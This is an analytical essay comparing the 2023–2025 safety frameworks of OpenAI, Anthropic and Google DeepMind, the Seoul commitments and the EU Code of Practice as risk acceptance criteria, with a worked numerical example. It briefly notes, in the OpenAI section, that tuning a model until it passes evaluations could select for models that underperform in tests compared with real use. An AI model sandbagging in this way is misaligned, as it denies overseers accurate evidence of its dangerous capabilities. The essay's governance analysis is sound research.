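OpenAI would give a model two scores in each category. For the pre-mitigation score, it would test the model without safeguards, including versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse, to find the worst case it knew how to produce. For the post-mitigation score, it would run the same evaluations with the safeguards in place. In a made-up example, a model without safeguards completes some online freelance jobs with assistance. With safeguards, its success rate falls to zero, and its autonomy score drops from Medium to Low. OpenAI would run evaluations as often as needed, including whenever effective compute more than doubled.

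The pre-mitigation score determined how much security the model needed, and a score of High or Critical required OpenAI to strengthen its defences against theft. The post-mitigation score determined whether OpenAI could proceed. A model capable of helping a biology student make a weapon could therefore go on sale if safeguards brought its score down to Medium. OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (February 2025) still described this as the current rule. OpenAI dropped it in the second version of its framework later that year.

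### An acceptance criterion in all but name?

The post-mitigation rule fits the definition of a risk acceptance criterion well. OpenAI set it in advance, applied it to the model with safeguards, and made release and further development depend on the result. A model could be released only if it scored Medium or lower. OpenAI also gave a short reason for each level. For Medium CBRN risk, it argued that the risk was limited because the people the model could help were already experts with reputations to protect.

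The comparison of scores before and after mitigation also resembles a later requirement in the Code. Under Measure 7.3, a company's Model Report must compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when its abilities are fully drawn out.

The main objection is that the scores measured capabilities instead of measuring risk directly. SaferAI asked OpenAI to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm at each level, for example the probability that an employee leaks a model and a terrorist uses it to kill 1% of the population. SaferAI argued that even a range for the probability, such as 0.1% to 1%, would be more informative than a capability level alone.

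The scores also could not reflect limits on access. OpenAI suggested that restricting a model to trusted users could be an effective mitigation, but the restriction would not change the evaluation results. To account for it, OpenAI's staff would have had to judge the risk separately from those results, and the framework contained no method for doing so.

SaferAI also found it unclear how OpenAI would lower a model's score. If OpenAI simply adjusted the training until the model no longer failed an evaluation, the model might still have the dangerous ability. The process could even select for models that perform worse in tests than in real use.

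OpenAI had said where it would stop, so reviewers could dispute those limits. SaferAI thought many of the High and Critical ceilings were substantially too high, and *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an otherwise fairly positive review, made the same complaint about the Critical ones.

On balance, OpenAI's rule was an acceptance criterion, though it used capability tests in place of risk estimates. It covered all four categories and applied to further development as well as release. Anthropic's red-teaming requirement was similar in that experts tested the model with its safeguards on, but it covered only the misuse of ASL-3 models.

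### Forecasts of future risk

Before each training run, Anthropic would forecast the model's capabilities, including the likelihood that it would reach the next ASL. These forecasts were internal, "not hard commitments", and meant only to inform people such as executives and the board. Anthropic said publicly that the ASL-3 requirements might become relevant "in the next year or two", and that there was a real risk that the next generation of models would qualify as ASL-3.

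OpenAI gave its forecasts more weight. Its rules on security, deployment and development applied if a model had reached the relevant pre-mitigation score or if OpenAI forecast that it would. In one hypothetical scenario, staff discover a better prompting technique and predict that a model's cybersecurity score will become Critical within six months, when training finishes. OpenAI then stops training until safeguards can keep the post-mitigation score at High or below, and strengthens its security. OpenAI made forecasts because protections such as stronger security take time to build. The Preparedness team, which ran the evaluations, was to include forecasts in monthly reports to the company's leadership and board. But OpenAI published no estimate of when its real models would reach High or Critical.

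### The two frameworks against the seven elements

| Element | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tiers | Partly met: a measurable threshold for autonomy but not for misuse | Partly met: four levels for each risk, but no finished tests |
| 2. Decision rule | Partly met: rules for each level, none for overall risk | Partly met: a clear rule for each risk, none for their combined effect |
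| 3. Justification | Not met | Partly met: a short rationale for each level |
| 4. Safety margin | Partly met: the sixfold buffer | Not met |
| 5. Safeguards for each tier | Met for ASL-2 and ASL-3 | Partly met: mostly examples of possible measures |
| 6. Timeline estimates | Partly met: "in the next year or two" | Not met |
| 7. Proceeding only if risk is acceptable | Met, with an emergency exception | Met |

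Several of these marks are debatable. OpenAI's levels are tiers in the Code's sense if a description in words counts as measurable. The sample evaluations in the framework had "X%" in place of results and pass marks, so an outsider could not have used them to score a model.

OpenAI's decision rule was clearer than Anthropic's, but it considered each risk category separately and not the overall risk. SaferAI warned that a model just below the threshold in every category might be more dangerous than one that exceeded the threshold in a single category.

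OpenAI tested for the "worst known case", which makes it less likely to underestimate a model and could also be considered a safety margin. But it made no allowance for abilities its testers might still miss, and a model that scored just below High could go on sale.

OpenAI's safeguards get a lower mark than Anthropic's because the framework only lists measures that protecting a High model "might" require, such as restricting access to a small group of named people. Anthropic committed to specific measures, including keeping records of inputs and outputs for at least 30 days.

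Anthropic receives only partial credit for its timeline estimate because it gave one rough date, supported by its tests of Claude 2, and no separate estimate for each risk.

Anthropic's commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of models is the strongest part of its policy. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anderson-Samways and colleagues recommended that other companies adopt the commitment. An advocate of such policies argued in the essay *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that Anthropic's policy made a pause more likely if the company could not build its protections quickly enough.

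Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent global catastrophe. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* objected that this clause "kills commitments". This criticism is too harsh, since Anthropic would have had to consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible. But Measure 4.2 of the Code has no such exception. OpenAI's framework had none either, although its leadership could approve changes to the framework, which the board could reverse.

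## 2024: Google DeepMind's framework, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's second version

Google DeepMind published its first safety framework on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. Anthropic rewrote its policy in October, while OpenAI kept its beta framework all year.

### Seven Critical Capability Levels

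Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) contained seven Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) in four fields.

| Field | What a model at the CCL could do |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware |
| Biosecurity (amateurs) | Significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats |
| Biosecurity (experts) | Significantly help an expert develop new threats that could cause a very severe incident |
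| Cybersecurity (automation) | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations |
| Cybersecurity (amateurs) | Enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks, such as disrupting critical infrastructure |
| Machine learning research, level 1 | Significantly accelerate AI research at a leading lab, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress |
| Machine learning research, level 2 | Fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

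To derive the levels, Google DeepMind identified the main paths through which a model could cause harm in each field. It then defined each CCL as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. In cybersecurity, for example, severe attacks on important targets require a lot of expertise at every stage, which prevents most amateurs from carrying them out. A model that is good at writing code, using tools and planning attacks could help them with the difficult steps. A model reaches the CCL when an amateur could use it to carry out such an attack.

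Machine learning research could lead to harm less directly, because malicious actors could use a model that speeds up AI development to build models with the other dangerous capabilities. At level 2, anyone with enough computing power might be able to build such models quickly.

Koessler and colleagues also wanted companies to map the paths to harm, but only after deciding how much risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind had not made that decision. Its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) marked where a model could first contribute to severe harm, but the framework gave no probabilities for judging whether the risk at that point was acceptable.

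The CCLs also covered fewer risks than the Code later specified. Google DeepMind left chemical, radiological and nuclear risks to future versions, although it was already testing its models for them. It also deferred misaligned AI, meaning systems that act against humans. The autonomy CCL concerned people misusing a model that can act independently, and no CCL covered manipulation.

### Early-warning tests

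Google DeepMind planned "early warning evaluations" to flag a model that might reach a CCL before the next round of testing. It aimed to run them after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the safety buffer as at least a sixfold increase in effective compute.

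A sixfold buffer is barely enough for a sixfold testing interval. Suppose a model would first trigger the test's warning at 100 units of effective compute and reach the CCL at 600. If Google DeepMind tests the model at 99 units and finds nothing, the next test is due at 594 units, when the model has almost reached the CCL. Anthropic's 2023 policy combined the same buffer with a fourfold interval, which left a larger margin before the threshold. Google DeepMind could have widened its own margin by using a larger buffer, since six was a minimum.

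Google DeepMind called the framework exploratory and had not yet put any of it into operation. It aimed to do so by early 2025, well before it expected the risks to materialise. It also still had to equip its testers with the best techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company planned to forecast when models would reach the CCLs, but the framework gave no dates for any of them. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) mentions a separate paper by the company's safety team in which expert forecasters made predictions about future capabilities.

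### Safeguards not yet matched to the levels

Google DeepMind described five levels of security for model weights and four levels of safeguards for deployment. Security ranged from ordinary industry practice to a level at which humans generally could not access the weights, roughly equal to the highest of RAND's five levels. The deployment safeguards started with standard safety training and filters. At the top level, the company would be highly confident that nobody could access the dangerous capability, but it considered how to achieve this technically an open research problem.

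The second-highest deployment level came close to an acceptance criterion. Google DeepMind would aim to keep the number of incidents "below a prespecified amount". That is a limit on residual risk, or at least on how often harm occurs. It would also set a target for the robustness of its safeguards, based on a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use), and release the model only after red-teamers had shown that the safeguards met the target. But Google DeepMind didn't give a maximum number of incidents or specify which CCLs would require this level.

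Google DeepMind did not assign a level of safeguards to any CCL. It promised to do so once it better understood the risks and how people would use its models. Until then, it would write a response plan after a model had triggered the early-warning tests. According to Dragan and colleagues, the plan should take into account "the overall balance of benefits and risks". HSE also allows operators to weigh costs and benefits, but only once a risk is out of the unacceptable region. Google DeepMind had defined no such region, so managers could have accepted a large risk for a large benefit without breaking a written limit.

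If a model triggered the tests before suitable safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause further deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. The company aimed to have "appropriate" security in place before any model reached a CCL, and "appropriate" deployment safeguards before it released a model at a CCL. Since it would decide what was appropriate only after the tests, a CCL in this first version triggered further work but was not part of an acceptance criterion.

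### What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the UK and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, xAI, Inflection AI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France in early 2025.

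The central commitment, the second of eight, requires companies to set out thresholds at which severe risks from a model or system, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Companies must assess whether a model has breached a threshold and monitor how close it is to doing so. They must also explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which the risk would be intolerable. Trusted actors, including the company's home government where appropriate, should help define the thresholds.

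Under the fourth commitment, companies may further develop and deploy a model only if they assess that the residual risks would stay below the thresholds. If no safeguards can achieve this, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

These were risk acceptance criteria, although the text did not use the term. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had therefore promised such criteria about fourteen months before the EU published the final Code. The table compares the two texts.

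| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Code of Practice, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Thresholds at which severe risks are intolerable unless adequately mitigated | Tiers and a rule for deciding whether risk is acceptable |
| Basis | Capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, deployment context or other factors | Capabilities for the four specified risks, with other metrics as optional additions |
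| Explanation | How the company decided on the thresholds, with examples of intolerable risk | Why the criteria and their use ensure acceptable risk |
| Safety margin | Not mentioned | "Appropriate" for the risk |
| Forecasts | None, but companies monitor how close a model is to a threshold | Estimates of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached |
| Proceeding | Only if residual risks stay below the thresholds | Only if the risk is acceptable |
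| Outside scrutiny | Public information, with more detail for trusted actors as appropriate | Full framework and Model Reports for the AI Office |

Under the Seoul commitments, a company had to say where risk would become intolerable and give examples, whereas the final Code lets a company publish risk tiers without labelling any of them unacceptable. The Code is more demanding on most other points, especially the safety margin and the forecasts, and it has a regulator who can question companies. The Seoul commitments were voluntary, and no outside body could enforce them.

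The Seoul text also let companies define thresholds by capability alone, which is hard to reconcile with the rule on residual risk. Suppose a company's threshold is the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. A filter that blocks dangerous requests lowers the risk, but the model still has the ability and remains above the threshold. To show that the residual risk is "below" the threshold, the company would need a measure of risk with the safeguards in place. OpenAI's post-mitigation scores were an attempt at such a measure. A company without one could still comply by defining what "adequately mitigated" means for each threshold, as Anthropic did in October.

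### Anthropic pairs thresholds with safeguards

In the second version of its policy, Anthropic stopped using "ASL" for classes of models and kept it only for sets of safeguards. Anthropic wrote that a Capability Threshold "serves as a trigger" for moving to a higher standard of protection. The Required Safeguards determined which protection the model needed. Anthropic intended these safeguards to bring the risk down to acceptable levels, so the judgement about acceptable risk was in the safeguards rather than the threshold.

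One of the policy's two thresholds covered CBRN weapons. Anthropic would compare what people with basic technical training could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. It admitted that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a confidential list of the abilities that would concern it, which it planned to share with organisations such as government AI safety institutes. Outsiders could understand the threshold, but they had no way to measure a model against it.

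The other threshold concerned AI research. A model would cross it by either fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic or causing a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024, the computing power used to train leading models had grown 4.2-fold a year, with better algorithms adding a further factor of 2.8 and improvements after training a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give growth in effective compute of about 35-fold a year. Anthropic defined a dramatic acceleration as two years of such progress in one, or 35 × 35, which it rounded to 1,000-fold. Either an observed or a projected increase of this size would count.

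For CBRN weapons, the Required Safeguards were the ASL-3 deployment and security standards. For AI research, Anthropic required at least ASL-3 security and expected to need more, including protection against theft by states and a strong argument about the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals. It postponed the details until a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours.

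This checkpoint replaced the autonomy threshold of 2023. If a model reached it, Anthropic would run further tests and speed up its preparations, because it no longer believed such abilities required ASL-3. Anthropic set no threshold for two of the Code's four specified risks: cyberattacks, which it would keep assessing, and persuasion, which it considered too poorly understood.

### A lower bar for red-teaming

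In 2023, Anthropic had promised to withhold an ASL-3 model until red-teaming found no risk of catastrophe. Version 2.0 required red-teaming to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to be able to consistently obtain information that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophic harm, compared with other available tools. This standard, which measures marginal risk, is less strict but more credible, since no test can show that a risk is zero. Anthropic set no number of hours or pass mark for the red-teaming, and argued that these would depend on other protections, such as how quickly it could respond to new attacks.

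To deploy a system, Anthropic also had to specify in advance what evidence would show that it was operating "within the accepted risk range". The policy did not state that range, which would have been an acceptance criterion in the full sense.

Anthropic listed the attackers that ASL-3 security did not have to stop, including states that targeted the company specifically and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Its stated reason for excluding them was that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. The 2023 policy lacked even a short justification of this kind for accepting a residual risk.

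The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, would decide whether the safeguards were sufficient. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, they could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some responses or storing the weights on an isolated network. If interim measures weren't possible either, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training any model that was at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place.

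A footnote weakened these commitments by allowing Anthropic to lower its Required Safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. This exception was broader than the one in the 2023 policy, which covered only extreme emergencies, because it could apply to an ordinary competitor.

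### Full assessments every six months

Anthropic replaced its fixed tests with a two-stage process. A preliminary assessment determined whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have undergone a full assessment. A model met this standard if it had a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Anthropic would then ideally complete the full assessment and decide what to do within about a month. The interval for accumulated improvements had been three months, but Anthropic had found that this led its teams to test frequently at the expense of quality.

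A full assessment had four parts:

- **Threat models:** Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and consequential paths to harm, and had not missed one that carried substantial risk.
- **Evaluations:** Tests had to provide strong evidence that the model lacked the dangerous abilities, and that poor results were not due to faulty test design.
- **Elicitation:** Testers had to work on versions without safety training and assume the resources of a realistic attacker.
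- **Forecasting:** Anthropic would make informal forecasts of how much further training and better techniques would improve the results before the next full assessment.

If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. Under the 2023 policy, a model reached ASL-3 by passing tests, so a badly designed test could have missed a dangerous model. The new rule was safer in that respect, but it depended on what the two executives considered "sufficiently" far below.

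Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of evaluation was "not currently mature enough" to predict how large a buffer it needed. Instead, the company had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold even after further improvements, unless there were surprising advances in widely accessible techniques. It meant this to account for someone fine-tuning or stealing the model in the months after testing. If a model was only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could restrict further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

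This allowance is broader than the old buffer because it covers what outsiders might do with a model. But it has no stated size, so outsiders can no longer calculate how far a model may grow between tests.

The forecasts covered test results over the next few months, which is much less than a timeline estimate in the Code's sense. Anthropic wanted to improve them until it could rely on them for judgements about risk. The policy gave no date for either threshold, not even a rough one like the "next year or two" given in 2023. It also didn't define the ASL-4 thresholds, although Anthropic would have to check a model against them before releasing it under ASL-3.

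### Five frameworks by the end of 2024

At least five AI developers had published safety frameworks by the end of 2024. METR usually counts twelve, but most of those published later. In November 2024, METR found only three detailed frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and mentioned a fourth policy from the coding startup Magic. Clark (2024) had described Magic's policy in *Import AI 378* in early July. METR overlooked NAVER's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024), which the South Korean internet company first published on 17 June.

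The other seven, from Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA, were all on the list that METR published in March 2025. Judging by their URLs, Cohere's framework dates from February 2025 and xAI's draft from 20 February, around the deadline set in Seoul. The seven were absent from METR's November list, which does not prove that they appeared later, because that list also omitted NAVER's framework. However, there is no evidence that any of them was published in 2024.

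Only four of the sixteen original Seoul signatories had a framework at the end of 2024, and three of those had published theirs before the summit. Some signatories missed the deadline, and METR's later index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as still without a framework. The index does not count IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, or Samsung, whose framework concerns AI on devices.

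### The three main frameworks on 31 December 2024

OpenAI had not changed its framework since 2023, but it had begun to apply it to more capable models. METR reports that in September 2024 OpenAI rated o1-preview and o1-mini Medium for CBRN risk because they could help experts plan how to create known biological threats. Medium was the highest rating that still allowed release.

The table describes the 2024 texts, which Google DeepMind replaced on 4 February 2025 and Anthropic next revised on 31 March 2025. Anthropic scores higher for justification than in 2023 because it gave reasons for its thresholds and for excluding some attackers. Google DeepMind explained why each CCL was dangerous, but not why any remaining risk would be acceptable.

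| Element | Anthropic, version 2.0 | OpenAI, beta version | Google DeepMind, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tiers | Partly met: two thresholds, one partly numerical, none for cyberattacks or manipulation | Partly met: four levels for each risk, but no finished tests | Partly met: seven CCLs, but no finished tests and none for manipulation |
| 2. Decision rule | Partly met: safeguards decide for each threshold, no rule for overall risk | Partly met: a clear rule for each risk, none for their combined effect | Not met: a response plan only after a model triggers the tests |
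| 3. Justification | Partly met: short reasons for thresholds and security limits | Partly met: a short rationale for each level | Not met |
| 4. Safety margin | Partly met: allowance for later improvements, of no stated size | Not met | Partly met: a buffer between tests |
| 5. Safeguards for each tier | Met for CBRN weapons, provisional for AI research | Partly met: mostly examples of possible measures | Not met: levels of safeguards, but not matched to CCLs |
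| 6. Timeline estimates | Not met: informal forecasts of test results | Not met | Not met: left to future work |
| 7. Proceeding only if risk is acceptable | Met, with an exception if a competitor lacks equivalent safeguards | Met | Partly met: a hold or further tests until "appropriate" safeguards are ready |

Of the other two, Magic had committed to finishing its tests and planning safeguards before releasing a model beyond the current frontier in coding. NAVER used a simple matrix under which it would not deploy a special-purpose system with a high need for safeguards.

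## 2024 and 2025: the argument over whether a capability threshold is an acceptance criterion

Anthropic's second policy described its Capability Thresholds as triggers, while the Seoul commitments required thresholds that mark intolerable risk. From mid-2024 on, researchers, critics and the companies argued over whether a capability threshold could be both a trigger and a mark of intolerable risk.

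Some treated a capability threshold as an acceptance criterion because the safeguards it triggers should bring the risk back to an accepted level. Critics said it was only a trigger because no company had stated what level of risk it accepted. The companies mostly defended it as a workable proxy for risk that they would need until someone could reliably estimate the probability of rare harms.

### Deriving thresholds from a limit on risk

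Koessler and colleagues count a capability threshold as a type of acceptance criterion because a developer may go ahead only if the model stays below the threshold or has adequate safeguards. They do not count compute thresholds, such as the AI Act's 10^25 operations, because training compute is too loosely connected to risk. They think regulators should use compute thresholds only to select models for closer scrutiny.

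They complained that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, without asking how likely that was. A company that ignores likelihood may set a threshold too strictly, for instance when the people who would misuse the model have no access to it. It may also accept far more risk from one capability than from another without noticing. If it estimated both risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths a year, it could compare them and spend its safety budget more consistently. Koessler and colleagues concede that the estimates alone would achieve this, though a limit gives the company an added reason to act on them.

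How much risk a limit allows also depends on what it covers. US regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, roughly the sum of the earlier limits. An AI company that divided biological risk into ten scenarios and applied an unchanged limit to each would tolerate up to ten times as much risk overall. The period matters too, because a limit on harm within twelve months could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

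Because estimates of AI risk were unreliable, Koessler and colleagues wanted limits on risk to inform decisions without determining them. A company that exceeded a limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. If the estimates suggested that a capability threshold was too lax, the company could still keep it because the capability had large benefits or because it had good reasons to distrust the estimates.

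This is a sensible response to poor data, but it means most decisions depend on the capability threshold. A limit that managers may override is a check on the acceptance criterion and cannot replace it. Koessler and colleagues expected to rely more on limits as estimates improved, and they thought regulators had the most legitimacy to set them.

### The industry's compromise

In February 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, defended current practice in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The Forum accepts that a limit on risk has the most direct link to harm in society. But aviation regulators can set such limits because they have data on past accidents and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have little historical data, their models may fail in unprecedented ways, and the harm depends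 on how people and institutions respond. Compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. The Forum therefore calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise" between risk thresholds and compute thresholds.

The Forum also admits that capability thresholds alone can miss how people will use a model after its release. It expects that limits on risk would be a more direct basis for decisions if robust methods of estimating risk became available. So the industry's position in early 2025 was close to that of Koessler and colleagues, except that the Forum did not ask companies to state a limit in the meantime.

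Four months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) distinguished two kinds of threshold. An "enabling capability threshold" is an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the company deployed the model without more safeguards. This category includes Anthropic's Capability Thresholds, Google DeepMind's CCLs and the capability thresholds in OpenAI's framework. A "residual risk threshold" determines whether the company may deploy the model, or train it further, once the safeguards are in place. On the Forum's account, then, reaching a capability threshold starts the process, and the residual risk threshold is the criterion for accepting the risk.

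The Forum's examples of that second kind of threshold are mostly vague. Amazon's is fairly specific. Its safeguards might pass if they prevent malicious actors from reliably drawing out the dangerous capability, which a tester could at least try to check. Microsoft assesses whether its measures effectively reduce potential harms. Like OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", that criterion leaves open how much risk is acceptable.

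The Forum argues that the answer depends on society's values and requires public debate. That is reasonable, but companies are releasing models before that debate has taken place, and they accept some level of risk with every release.

### Paired indicators of risk and control

SaferAI proposed the most detailed alternative. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. Ideally, the developer would express this tolerance as a probability and a severity per year. Where severity is hard to measure, the developer could describe a scenario and give only its probability, such as no more than a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure.

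The developer then translates this tolerance into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a sign of danger, usually a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities. A key control indicator measures how well safeguards work, for example the number of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) that succeed each month. The developer sets thresholds for them in pairs, so that when a model reaches a risk threshold, the safeguards must meet the matching control threshold. If they cannot, development stops until they can.

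Campos and colleagues give a fictional example. If a model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must have reached the third of RAND's five security levels to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. To set the 60% threshold, the developer could survey experts in several rounds, asking which tasks a model would have to perform before it added ten percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company. A test of such tasks would have a known connection to harm, which ordinary benchmarks lack.

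Any two of the risk tolerance, the capability and the strength of the safeguards determine the third. A company that has set a capability threshold and the accompanying safeguards has therefore also set a tolerance, whether or not it knows the figure. Campos and colleagues likewise argue that in existing frameworks, developers define their tolerance implicitly through their choice of safeguards, in a way most outsiders cannot interpret.

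The weak point is the calculation that connects the three. Campos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that linking capabilities to risks remains challenging with current methods. In their own example, experts would need to judge how many thieves the third security level keeps out, what the rest would do with the model, and how much damage would follow.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 100 groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. Without safeguards, a company's new model would raise that chance to 0.5%, which is enough to cross the company's capability threshold. The company has also set a risk limit: the model may add no more than 0.05 successful attacks a year, or one every 20 years on average.

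Without safeguards, the model adds 0.4 percentage points to each group's chance of success. Over 100 attempts a year, this adds 0.4 successes. Safeguards reduce that figure in proportion to how much of the model's help they block.

| Share of the help blocked | Additional successes a year | Average interval | Within the limit of 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.02 | 50 years | Yes |
| 80% | 0.08 | 12.5 years | No |
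| None | 0.4 | 2.5 years | No |

The model crosses the capability threshold in all three cases, since its underlying abilities are the same, but the risk is acceptable only with the strongest safeguards. Safeguards must block at least 87.5% of the help to meet the limit. If a company publishes only its capability threshold, outsiders know that it will add safeguards to this model, but not whether it would accept safeguards that block only 80%.

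The example uses a standard calculation. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm from each success, then subtracts the harm that would have occurred without AI. The example leaves out the harm from each success by treating all successful attacks as equally harmful. A model that made attacks deadlier but no more frequent would easily meet the 0.05 limit, so a complete limit also has to specify severity.

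### What a safety margin has to cover

With safeguards that block 95% of the help, the estimated risk is 0.02 and the limit is 0.05. The true risk could therefore be up to 2.5 times the estimate without exceeding the limit. This is the company's safety margin, and several kinds of mistake could use it up.

The safeguards may get worse. If attackers find new jailbreaks and the share of help blocked falls from 95% to 85%, three times as much help gets through and the model adds 0.06 successes a year, which is over the limit.

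The company may also have underestimated the model. Suppose its testers failed to draw out everything the model can do, or users later connect it to better tools, and the true chance of success without safeguards is 1.3% instead of 0.5%. The model then adds 1.2 percentage points per attempt, and even safeguards that block 95% of that increase leave 0.06 additional successes a year.

The number of attempts could change too. If news of the model encourages another 50 groups to try, there will be 150 attempts a year, each with a 0.12% chance of success under the strongest safeguards. That gives 0.18 expected successes a year, compared with 0.1 without the model, an increase of 0.08. Most of the increase comes from new groups that would succeed without the model's help but would not have tried without the news. Better filters would do little to reduce this part of the increase, and no test of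 the model's capabilities would detect it.

Smaller mistakes can also combine. Suppose the company counted 100 groups already making attempts when there were 150, the unguarded model adds 0.6 percentage points instead of 0.4, and the safeguards block 92% of the help. Each of these errors alone would put the result at about 0.03, comfortably within the limit. Together they produce 0.072, because the errors multiply. A company that checks each assumption separately could wrongly conclude that its margin is wide enough.

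The compute buffers in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's early frameworks would not have covered failing safeguards or additional attackers. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers often apply capability thresholds without any safety margin. The right size for a margin is also hard to determine without a stated limit. In the example, the factor of 2.5 exists only because the company chose 0.05.

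### Tripwires and ladders

Developers use capability thresholds in two ways, which explains some of the disagreement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes some thresholds as tripwires, which lead to outcomes such as "do not release", and cites Meta's framework as an example. Anthropic and OpenAI set a series of thresholds, each of which requires particular safeguards.

A tripwire that really ended development or release would be an acceptance criterion, though a crude one. In the worked example, it would block the model in all three cases, including the one where the risk is acceptable. A ladder allows for safeguards, but it is an acceptance criterion only if each step specifies how strong they must be. If the company's framework required safeguards that block 80% of the help, that rule would determine whether the model could be released. The company would also be accepting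 0.08 additional successes a year, perhaps without having calculated the figure. If the framework required only "appropriate" safeguards, managers could choose any row of the table.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, reads Anthropic's policy favourably in its *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). It treats the capability thresholds as a qualitative boundary marking the most risk that Anthropic considers acceptable to manage with its existing safeguards. This reading works for a model just below a threshold, which Anthropic may release without adding protections. For a model above the threshold, the decision depends on the new safeguards, and the boundary does not indicate how much risk may remain.

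Critics put more weight on the missing figure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) accepts that a capability threshold works as an implicit risk tolerance, but calls for companies to state the maximum risk they will accept. Papadatos, who co-wrote the framework with Campos, argued in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that companies typically compare test results with capability thresholds without estimating the actual risk. In an August 2025 talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos added that no company had said in advance, for all its risks, which test score would make it stop. He also found the thresholds hard to criticise because companies almost never published the scenarios behind them. An outsider who doesn't know which attack a company has in mind cannot tell whether its threshold is too high.

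The critics are right that a capability threshold alone does not set the accepted level of risk, but they sometimes ask for more than an acceptance criterion needs. A building code can require a certain wall thickness without giving the probability of collapse, and an inspector can still reject a building under it. A detailed safeguard standard works the same way. But a company needs at least a rough idea of the risk it is accepting to answer whether the standard is strict enough, or whether replacing one safeguard with another has kept the same level of protection.

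### How well can anyone estimate a rare harm?

The case for using capability thresholds as a proxy depends on how unreliable risk estimates are. Koessler and colleagues give several reasons to doubt these estimates. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers understand poorly how AI systems work and why they fail. Knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about the number, abilities and motives of possible attackers.

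*Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the deeper objection that analysts can assign probabilities only to distinct events that somebody can describe, and some of the harms from advanced AI may be ones that nobody has yet imagined. This is a good reason to distrust any figure for a model's total risk. It doesn't favour capability thresholds, however, because developers derive those from imagined scenarios too, and so would miss the same harms.

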